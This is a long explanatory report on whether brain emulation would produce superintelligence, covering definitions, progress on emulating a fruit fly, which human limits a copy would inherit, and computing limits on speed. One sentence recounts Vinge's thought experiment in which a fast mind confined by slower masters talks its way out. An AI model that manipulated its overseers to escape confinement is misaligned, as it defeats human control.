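# Whether Brain Emulation Would Yield Superintelligence

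## What brain emulation and superintelligence mean

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but people have long disagreed about how intelligent such an emulation would be. One view is that a copy of a person would keep that person's biases and limits, and so would be no more intelligent than a person. Another is that running the copy much faster than a brain, and starting a great many copies, would be enough for superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about brains and computers and partly about what "superintelligence" means.

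### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

A brain works through neurons, cells that collect signals from other neurons and fire a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the combined signal is strong enough. One neuron influences another at a junction called a synapse. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and their strength varies widely. With experience, synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. Brains learn through these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity, so a model that copied the connections but left out plasticity could not learn anything lasting after the scan.

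*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides copying a brain into three steps. The first is to scan it, which in practice means preserving a dead brain chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each slice. Experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop that the paper grew out of thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Next, software has to turn the images into a model by tracing each cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses and estimating how each part behaves. Then a computer runs the model forward in time, along with a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings.

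In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's behaviour, while an emulation has to produce that behaviour through the same internal process. In their formal version, the brain has a state x(t), which a rule f updates at each step using the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, turns the state into outputs, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

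*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. It should also have skills and weaknesses that the original person never displayed.

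Even an excellent emulation would not match its original spike for spike. Brains are noisy, and networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise. That standard is more than enough for judging intelligence.

To copy a brain this way, engineers need a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another, but they do not need to know how the parts together produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, if only to tell which data matter and to test the result. Still, a team could succeed in building a working mind while having very little idea how to build a better one.

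How detailed the list of parts must be is an open question. The plan relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level make no functional difference to what happens above it. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a program by copying its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level for brains lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

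They also list grades of success, from an inventory of the brain's parts up to a copy that is conscious or that counts as the same person as the original. The argument about superintelligence needs only the middle of that list: an emulation, conscious or not, that has the full human capacity to learn, keeps most of its original's memories and skills, and can do a job that a person could do.

### How far the work has got

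Nothing close to an emulation of a human brain exists. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped in such detail were about a cubic millimetre. No one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The team also scored computer models on ten criteria, and none did well on all ten.

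The fruit fly has attracted the most attention. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. A newer map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware).

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a simplified model of the fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced the result for the company and put the model's behavioural accuracy at 91%, but acknowledged that it has no plasticity and cannot form long-term memories. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), describes a more modest result. Simulated tastes and dust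 activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and a few of its output neurons then select commands such as turning or grooming. Controllers in the body model, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, produce the movements.

Neuroscientists objected that this arrangement shows little about the brain model. The newsletter essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) could replace the connectome with little change to the video. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington even trained a system built on a worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly body. In the same article, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

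Work on the human brain is at the planning stage. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of it on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

Emulation of a human brain may be a long way off or may never happen. The rest of this report assumes that a working emulation is possible and examines what would follow.

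### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gave the usual definition in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of one of the book's chapters. This excludes a program that beats every grandmaster at chess, which is only one domain, and a person who is only slightly better than everyone at everything. The comparison has to be with the best human minds, as Bostrom had made explicit in the 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*; otherwise most specialists would be superhuman in their own fields.

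Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. One is speed superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, an online glossary entry, describes as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation. In a passage reproduced in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times brain speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times brain speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right, since five hours at the lower speedup is nearly six years of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), and eight hours at the higher one is a little over nine hundred years.

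Copying is the route to collective superintelligence. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, this consists of a large number of smaller intellects working together, whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. If companies and research communities count as present cognitive systems, a thousand copies of a good engineer would have to far outperform the best engineering firms, not just one engineer.

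Bostrom's earlier essay, from 1998, set a stricter standard for groups. It denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under that standard, it matters whether a crowd of emulations would behave as one mind, as well as how much it could get done.

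The remaining form is quality superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. "Qualitatively" is vague, and Bostrom explains it mostly by analogy. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* mentions the gaps between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a particular cognitive capability. A mind of this kind could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, so an unaltered copy of a human brain would not obviously qualify.

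That concession may weaken the case for emulation less than it seems to. Bostrom separates what a system can do directly from what it can eventually bring about, and holds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time produce the others. Even if fast emulations were not quality superintelligences themselves, they might design one. But this is a prediction about research, which could be wrong, and it does not follow from calling the emulations superintelligent.

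### Whether speed counts as intelligence

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar distinction two decades earlier. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) imagines a mind locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than it does, and suggests that within some years of its own time it would find a way to talk itself out. Vinge counts a sped-up human mind as superintelligent but treats it as the lesser kind, which he calls "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. Vinge finds it hard to say what it would be like, but the difference "appears to be profound", since a dog's mind run very fast would presumably remain a dog's mind.

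In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses a stricter scale. He defines "AI" as an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

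By this standard, a faithful copy of an average person is AI. So is a faithful copy of the most intelligent person alive, because it matches the human maximum but doesn't exceed it, and it remains AI even when run ten thousand or a million times faster. By Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, the same sped-up copy is a superintelligence. No experiment could overturn either classification, so two people could agree on every fact about an emulation and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

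Both choices of words are defensible. Chalmers wants to know whether each generation of machines could design a more intelligent one, and keeping speed out of the measure helps with that question. But Chalmers also proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning what a system outputs or is disposed to output. Someone who saw only the outputs would find it hard to call a system merely human-level if it produced several years' worth of first-rate research in an afternoon.

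Bostrom's speed superintelligence requires only a *typical* human mind, much accelerated, while his general definition of superintelligence requires performance far above human levels in virtually every domain. Meeting the first definition may not guarantee meeting the second. A typical person with six years to spare could probably write a thesis, but it is much less clear that the same person could outdo the best living mathematicians with six thousand years. If they could not, some speed superintelligences are not superintelligences by the general definition.

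Chalmers has a second reason for doubting that emulation leads past the human level, which does not depend on a stipulation. Chalmers calls a way of making intelligence an extendible method if it can easily be improved to give more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because it is unclear how to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulation looks similar, because past a certain point a better emulation is a more accurate copy of the same mind, not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different because engineers can probably keep improving the learning algorithm. Chalmers allows that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, and that emulations on fast hardware or in large clusters might reach AI+ much sooner than humans would without them. Chalmers and Bostrom therefore hold similar views on what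 fast emulations might *lead to*.

Apart from how intelligence is defined, the question is which tasks a faster mind would do better. On tasks with a deadline, a sufficiently fast emulation of a competent person would outperform every human. It would also succeed, and sooner, at tasks a human could complete given several lifetimes. Speed would not help with tasks that no human mind could do however long it worked. How much of science, engineering or strategy falls into each category is a factual question that no definition of intelligence will settle.

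Chalmers suggests asking about particular capacities, such as programming or scientific reasoning, instead of using the disputed word "intelligence". The question is then whether a system with more of one capacity is better at creating systems with still more of it. Someone who thinks an emulation would be "only human" and someone who thinks it would be superintelligent can both answer that question, and they may disagree less about the answer than about which label to use.

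## Which human limits a faithful copy would inherit

The view that an emulation would be "only human" starts from what it means for an emulation to succeed. Set out in steps, the inheritance argument is:

1. An emulation succeeds to the extent that it reproduces what a particular brain does.
2. That brain's biases and limits are part of what it does.
3. So a better emulation is a more accurate copy of a human, and not a more intelligent one.

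People who work on emulation mostly accept the first premise. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, defended it in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, its 2026 criticism of Eon's virtual fly. An ordinary AI agent succeeds if it gets through a maze efficiently, whatever method it uses. According to Carboncopies, an emulation earns a better score only if its neurons fire in the patterns and rhythms of the living animal's, not if it finishes the maze sooner. By that standard, engineers who copied a forgetful person and got somebody with a perfect memory would have made a mistake.

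Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, lists cognitive biases, limited working memory, slow learning and an inability to multitask as human limits, and concludes that emulating the brain faithfully would "deliberately impose unnecessary weaknesses on AI". This is mainly advice to engineers about how best to build AI, and it could be good advice even if emulations did eventually become superintelligent.

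Chalmers questions whether emulation is an extendible method while presenting an argument that human-level AI would soon lead to AI+. The argument has three premises: if people produce AI at all, they will produce it by an extendible method; they will soon be able to extend that method; and extending it will yield AI+. The last two follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Emulation is an awkward case for that premise because, beyond a certain point, better emulation does not give more intelligent systems. Chalmers concludes that emulation "on its own is not clearly a path to AI+". A few sentences later, Chalmers drops the "clearly" and writes that emulation will not suffice for AI+ on its own and that some other path would have to supplement it.

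A crude emulation that kept losing track of conversations would become more intelligent as its builders corrected it. The gains would stop once the copy matched its original, so its intelligence would be limited to that of the person scanned, who could be well above average.

The second premise is harder to assess, because a brain does many things. It reasons and remembers, but it also burns glucose and catches infections, and an emulation doesn't have to do the last two. Carboncopies argues that an emulation's purpose determines which functions its builders must reproduce and which parts of the underlying machinery they can replace. So to judge whether a copy would inherit a human limit, we need to know where that limit comes from.

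### Sorting the limits by cause

A faithful copy would inherit the limits that come from the brain's organisation, meaning which cells connect to which, how strongly, and by what rules the connections change. It would avoid limits that come from living tissue or the body that supports it, since a computer has neither. Chalmers draws much the same distinction for enhanced biological brains, which he says would probably face speed limits because they are biological, and perhaps also cognitive limits because of their architecture.

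| Limit | Where it comes from | Would a faithful copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of about four items | Organisation | Yes |
| Behavioural throughput of roughly 10 bits per second | Probably organisation, though nobody has found the mechanism | Yes, per second of subjective time |
| Slow learning | Organisation, including the rules of plasticity | Yes, per second of subjective time |
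| Systematic biases, such as anchoring and base-rate neglect | Organisation, and partly habit | Yes, at least at first |
| Signal speed of at most about 120 metres per second | Tissue | Not in outside time, if the computer is fast enough |
| Finite blood oxygen | Tissue | Only if the builders chose to model it |
| Hunger | Body | Only if the simulated body sends hunger signals |
| Infection and death from disease | Tissue and body | No |
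| Need for sleep | Disputed | Unknown |

Ishikawa's case against emulation includes both kinds of limit. Anchoring and limited working memory would survive copying, but the brain's restricted energy supply and slow nerve conduction need not. The table slightly simplifies signal speed, because a faithful model has to keep the delays between neurons, whose relative timing affects what a network does. But those delays are in simulated time, and a computer need not take a full second to run a simulated second.

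Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that builders might leave out some biological processes because they seem irrelevant to thinking, and others because they are undesirable, such as finite blood oxygen. Leaving out the oxygen limit removes a constraint on the tissue but adds no new ability. The same is true of the limit set by skull size. A copy with unlimited room and energy still has the original's design until somebody alters it.

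A copy would inherit some illnesses but not others. It could not catch influenza, but if a person's depression comes from how their circuits work, the scan would carry it over. Whether a copy would need sleep depends on what sleep is for, which scientists dispute. If sleep mainly clears away waste that builds up in waking tissue, a copy would not need it. But sleep may also consolidate the day's memories and readjust synapses, in which case a copy would need it for the same reason the original did.

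### Working memory

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and use at one moment, such as the digits of a telephone number while dialling it. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, give or take two, and *Artificial Stupidity* still uses that figure to describe the limits of human processing. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the true figure is about four. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), which looks for bottlenecks in mathematical problem-solving, cites both Miller and Cowan.

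The two numbers differ mainly because people can work around the limit by silently repeating items or grouping them. Someone who recognises 1066 as a date has one thing to remember instead of four. Cowan reviewed experiments in which these tricks were hard to use, and concluded that most adults then hold between three and five items.

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) describes an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked for as many letters as possible, they could name three or four. But when a cue indicated which row to report after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Most of the array must therefore have been available to them for an instant. The bottleneck came afterwards, when they had to remember the letters long enough to name them.

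Critics have mostly attacked the idea of a fixed number of slots. Some argue that working memory is instead a limited resource that people can spread over many items, remembering each one less precisely. It is also unclear what counts as one item, since a chess master sees one familiar arrangement where a beginner sees eight separate pieces. Neither objection means an emulation would escape the limit, because a faithful copy has whatever the brain has, whether that is four slots or a small pool of some resource.

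### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, claim in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find the rate for a task, Zheng and Meister estimate how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, allow for some being more predictable than others, and ignore variation that doesn't affect the result.

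Typing is their simplest example. An expert types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. This rate doesn't include how hard the typist strikes the keys. Typists depend on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

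People process information slowly even in tasks that involve hardly any movement. To check whether slow fingers were the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they study the cube before moving it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record-setting solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Record holders in memory contests had similar rates, at about 18 bits per second for the order of a shuffled pack of cards and about 5 for binary digits.

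*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the method to 1952, when Hick found that people's reaction times grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, as they would if people processed information at a constant rate. Fitts later applied the method to aimed movements.

Estimates of how fast people process information range from roughly 3 to 50 bits per second, depending on the task. Zheng and Meister's own table includes rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. Part of the spread comes from what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds but about 13 if one counts words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making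 Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that cognitive control, the set of processes that choose what to attend to, handles only 3 or 4 bits per second. Even the top of the range is tiny compared with the billion or so bits per second that the eye's receptors can transmit.

The New York Times (2024) reported a different criticism from Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, who said the rate would be vastly higher if the definition included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove per second. By that measure, a mathematician who spends a year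 finding out whether a conjecture is true has produced one bit of information on the central question, so the rate is a poor guide to the quality of thought.

For emulation, the cause of this slowness matters more. Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that thought is slow because neurons are noisy and the brain has to average over thousands of them to get a reliable signal. If that were the cause, software without the noise might think faster. But a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about 2 bits a spike, can carry roughly as much information as the whole person's behaviour does. The tasks don't seem to need many neurons either, since one published circuit model reproduces many features of monkeys' perceptual decisions with only 2,000 simulated neurons.

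Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to central thought proceeding one step at a time, while the senses handle thousands of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this restriction evolved because the first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place at a time. But they know of no convincing account of what in the brain enforces it. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery". In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it", which goes further than the evidence because nobody knows what causes the restriction.

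Engineers who copied a brain faithfully would also copy whatever makes it think about one thing at a time, even if they didn't understand how it worked.

### Slow learning and systematic bias

A throughput of 10 bits per second also limits how much a person can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at that rate, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. By their rough upper estimate, the brain's synapses could store 50 terabytes, about ten thousand times more. If they are right, people learn slowly because information comes in slowly, and giving a copy more storage would not make it learn faster.

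One objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. However extensive the rewiring, the kittens' brains had learned only that edges come in a narrower range of angles than usual, which is about 2 bits of information. This reply works well for simple statistics of that kind, but less obviously for skills such as riding a bicycle, where it is hard to say what somebody has learned, let alone measure it in bits.

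Ishikawa compares human learning with machine learning. A deep neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learned to classify a standard collection of photographs with 75.3% accuracy in 74.7 seconds, and another program learned relationships between words from over a billion words of text in under ten minutes. Children take years to learn, but a young child can hold a conversation after hearing far fewer than a billion words. A copy would inherit both this slowness and the ability to learn from relatively few examples.

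A faithful copy would inherit human biases, which are usually what people mean when they call an emulation "only human". One is anchoring, which is letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Another is base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something is. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test catches every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of a thousand people, about fifty healthy ones and one ill one will test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of being ill. Many people, including doctors, put the chance at 95%.

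An emulation of somebody who makes this mistake would make it too, at least at first. It is less clear how fundamental such errors are. A short course in probability teaches many people to avoid this one, and a copy that can learn could take the course. Other biases survive training and may reflect something more basic about how brains judge evidence. A copy would therefore inherit its original's errors along with whatever ability the original had to correct them.

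### Whether a copy might fall short of its original

All of this treats the original's ability as an upper limit. A flawed copy could be much less capable than the original, and some flaws would be hard to notice.

The simplest flaw in a copy would be missing synapses. Linssen and Koene mention that manual checks of a map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggested that some synapses had been missed. If memories are stored in synapses, a human copy with similar omissions might wake up with something like amnesia. However, Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, collects evidence that synapses cannot fully explain memory. Fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small protrusions that carry synapses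 are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Cook proposes that the machinery for reading genes stores long-term memories, an idea he acknowledges is speculative, and most neuroscientists still hold the synaptic view. But if anything like this is true, a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what a person knows.

Errors in plasticity, the way synapses change with use, would be harder to spot. An emulation needs rules for how much each synapse strengthens when two cells fire together, how long the change lasts, and how dopamine or stress affects it. In a living brain, those rules depend on a great deal of chemistry inside the cell. Drugs that shift the chemistry can affect memory and emotion without first rewiring the brain. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional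 events.

A copy with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore be like a person on a drug that they can never stop taking. It would probably seem fine at first, because talking and reasoning depend mostly on existing wiring, which is fairly robust. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. Problems would appear later, as the copy learned the wrong amount from each experience and its moods and habits drifted. *Asterisk*'s "We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains" includes in its definition of a true simulation that errors should not build up over time. That is a demanding test for a mind, especially a fast one, because at ten thousand times brain speed, a year's worth of drift would appear in less than an hour.

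Genetic studies suggest that the details that affect how well a copy thinks may be small. Linssen and Koene describe a common variation in the COMT gene, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. More available dopamine is associated with better performance on memory tests, so a modeller who got this one enzyme slightly wrong could plausibly change the copy's performance. Linssen and Koene also cite studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. An error in one of the corresponding mechanisms might not matter, but errors in a hundred could add up, and random changes to a working system are more likely to make it worse than better.

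Mandelbaum, a philosopher, sees a more basic problem with the usual hope that a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring has been known since 1986, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. A drug can put someone to sleep or make them hallucinate within minutes, probably without changing a single connection.

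Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation must take one of two views. One is that consciousness depends on the specific biology of the brain, in which case a computer copy would not have it. The other is that what matters is still function, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below. The second view would keep emulation possible in principle but remove most of its practical appeal, because engineers would have to record and understand far more.

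Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something is partly a matter of feeling a certain way. If so, a copy without feelings might have no desires, and even a billion human-level copies would not solve a problem unless something moved them to work on it. If beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action, the copies might not have beliefs either, and would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to operate.

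The first half of this argument is strong against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough, but many advocates of emulation don't think so, and the 2007 Oxford workshop had already allowed for modelling the chemistry inside cells. The second half is weaker because an emulation, by definition, reproduces its original's behaviour, so an idle copy of a hard-working chemist would be a failed emulation, whatever the cause. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt that builders will succeed at the level of detail they hope for, but it does not show that a successful copy would lack drive.

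### How anyone would know

Builders would need tests to tell a good copy from a subtly damaged one, and there is no agreed set. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this to AI, where no single score measures intelligence. They suggest combining three tests: checking how well the copy predicts neural activity, comparing its behaviour in a body with the original's, and disturbing particular neurons to see whether the copy and the brain react alike.

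Linssen and Koene examine more closely what "faithful" should mean for a person. The builders of any emulation must compromise on how many segments to divide each neuron into, how many digits to store for each synapse, and how short to make the time step, since halving it roughly doubles the computation. No theory establishes which settings are good enough, and their effects interact. Linssen and Koene therefore propose measuring fidelity by testing both the network's activity and the emulated person's skills across many domains, and looking for the settings that score best within a given budget. They also want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of standardised tests.

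One prediction is that companies will offer different versions of an emulation, some of them "cognitively superior" and more expensive. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a faithful copy would inherit human limits. If versions are judged by how closely they match the original, none can be better than an exact copy. But a company competing on test scores would have a reason to keep an error that improved memory, and would then be selling an altered brain as an accurate one.

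Some kinds of fidelity matter much less than others for superintelligence. If a copy lost its childhood memories but could still do original mathematics, the loss would be a tragedy for the person but would barely weaken the case for superintelligence. A copy that remembered everything but could no longer learn might preserve more of the person, but it would weaken the case far more, since it could make little use of a thousand years of subjective time. The most important tests are therefore tests of learning over long periods. These are also the slowest to carry out and the hardest to interpret, because people change over the years anyway.

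### Inheriting the strengths as well

If the copy is faithful, the first premise of the inheritance argument applies to everything the brain does, including what it does well. Chalmers relies on this earlier in the same paper when he argues that human-level AI is possible. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation will behave roughly as a human does, which is enough to make it as intelligent as one. A critic who says a faithful copy would inherit anchoring and base-rate neglect must therefore accept that it would also inherit language, curiosity and the ability to see that a proof has gone wrong.

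People have also achieved a great deal despite these limits, so how much a mind can hold at one moment is a poor measure of what it can eventually produce. Isaac Newton presumably had a working memory of about four items and a throughput of a few bits per second, as did the scientists who later corrected his work. They compensated by writing things down, learning to treat complicated ideas as single items, and checking one another's work. An emulation could use all of these methods.

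The inheritance argument establishes that one unaltered copy running at the speed of a brain will be about as intelligent as the person it came from, or less intelligent if the copying went badly. It has no premise about how fast the copy runs or how many copies there are, and it no longer applies once somebody changes the design.

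## How fast an emulated brain could run

The usual argument that an emulation could be extremely fast is based on comparing the parts of a brain with those of a computer. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast. So it seems natural to expect that an emulated brain would think millions of times faster than a biological one.

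Bostrom's examples use speedups of ten thousand and a million, where the speedup is the number of seconds an emulation experiences per second of outside time. The passage that Milan reproduces includes a thesis written in an afternoon and a millennium of work done in a day. It also describes a mind at ten thousand times brain speed reading a book in a few seconds and watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The reading time is roughly correct, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds. Several hours is somewhat too long for the teacup, because a cup falls a metre in just under half a second, which the emulation would experience as about an hour and a quarter. These examples illustrate what such speeds would be like, but they are not evidence that a computer could reach them.

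### Why fast parts do not make a fast brain

A processor does much less in one cycle than a neuron does between spikes. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron, leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away and fires when it crosses a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this model takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. At 20 operations, a processor that does two billion a second could run one such neuron 100,000 times faster than real time, or 100,000 neurons in real time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once, and a computer has far fewer processors, so each processor has to simulate a great many neurons in turn. These figures also leave out the synapses, which outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one and usually account for most of the computation.

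The advantage in signal speed shrinks as well, because large computers are much bigger than brains. A signal travelling at 120 metres per second crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. A signal in a cable travels at about two thirds of the speed of light, so it crosses a 100-metre machine hall in 0.0005 milliseconds. That is 2,500 times faster, but only a thousandth of the original ratio of two and a half million. To get the full ratio, engineers would have to fit the emulation into a space the size of a brain.

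### The time available for each step

Most brain simulators advance in small steps of simulated time, typically 0.1 milliseconds each. In each step the computer updates the neurons, passes on their spikes and waits for every processor to finish before the next step. Longer steps reduce the computation needed but can distort the result. SpiNNaker, a computer built specially for simulating neurons, was designed to use steps of 1 millisecond. But *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard model of a patch of cortex needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly on that machine.

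Since 0.1 milliseconds is 100 microseconds, an emulation with a speedup of S has 100/S microseconds of real time to complete each step.

| Speedup | Real time per step | Distance light travels in that time | Cycles of a 2-gigahertz processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km | 200,000 |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 20,000 |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | 200 |
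| 10,000 | 0.01 microseconds | 3 m | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds | 3 cm | 0.2 |

At a speedup of a million, the computer would have to finish each step of the emulation in a fifth of a clock cycle. More processors wouldn't help, because none of them could complete an operation in that time.

Current networks become a limit at much lower speedups. Senk and colleagues put the latency of a modern supercomputer network, the time even the shortest message takes to arrive, at about half a microsecond, compared with 5 microseconds for an older one. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that has run a human-scale brain model. At a speedup of 100, one hop would take slightly longer than the whole time step.

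This calculation assumes that every spike must arrive by the next step, but most can arrive later. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and affect the next cell. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) gives delays of a fraction of a millisecond between close neighbours and several milliseconds between brain regions. Simulators therefore exchange spikes only once per minimum delay, and can update each neuron several times in between. Suppose engineers could place neurons so that every connection between machines had a delay of at least 2 milliseconds. At a speedup of 1,000, the machines would then have 2 microseconds for each exchange instead of 0.1, and a good present-day network might be fast enough for that.

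In the human-scale model of Feng and colleagues, messages between processes had an average of 76 steps to arrive, but some had only one. Their program sends the urgent spikes first and uses any spare time to send others early. Together with better routing, this made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software. The gain is useful but well short of the 76-fold gain that the average delay might suggest.

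### Computation, memory and communication

The computation an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and no later work has settled which part of that range is right. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, gives about 10¹⁹ operations per second, or ten exaflops, for running a moderately detailed model of a human brain in real time. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers, does about 1.7 exaflops, and the largest AI clusters have higher theoretical peaks. So at this level of detail, computing power is not the main obstacle to running a brain at normal speed. A faster emulation needs proportionally more computing power, which engineers can supply by dividing the neurons among more chips.

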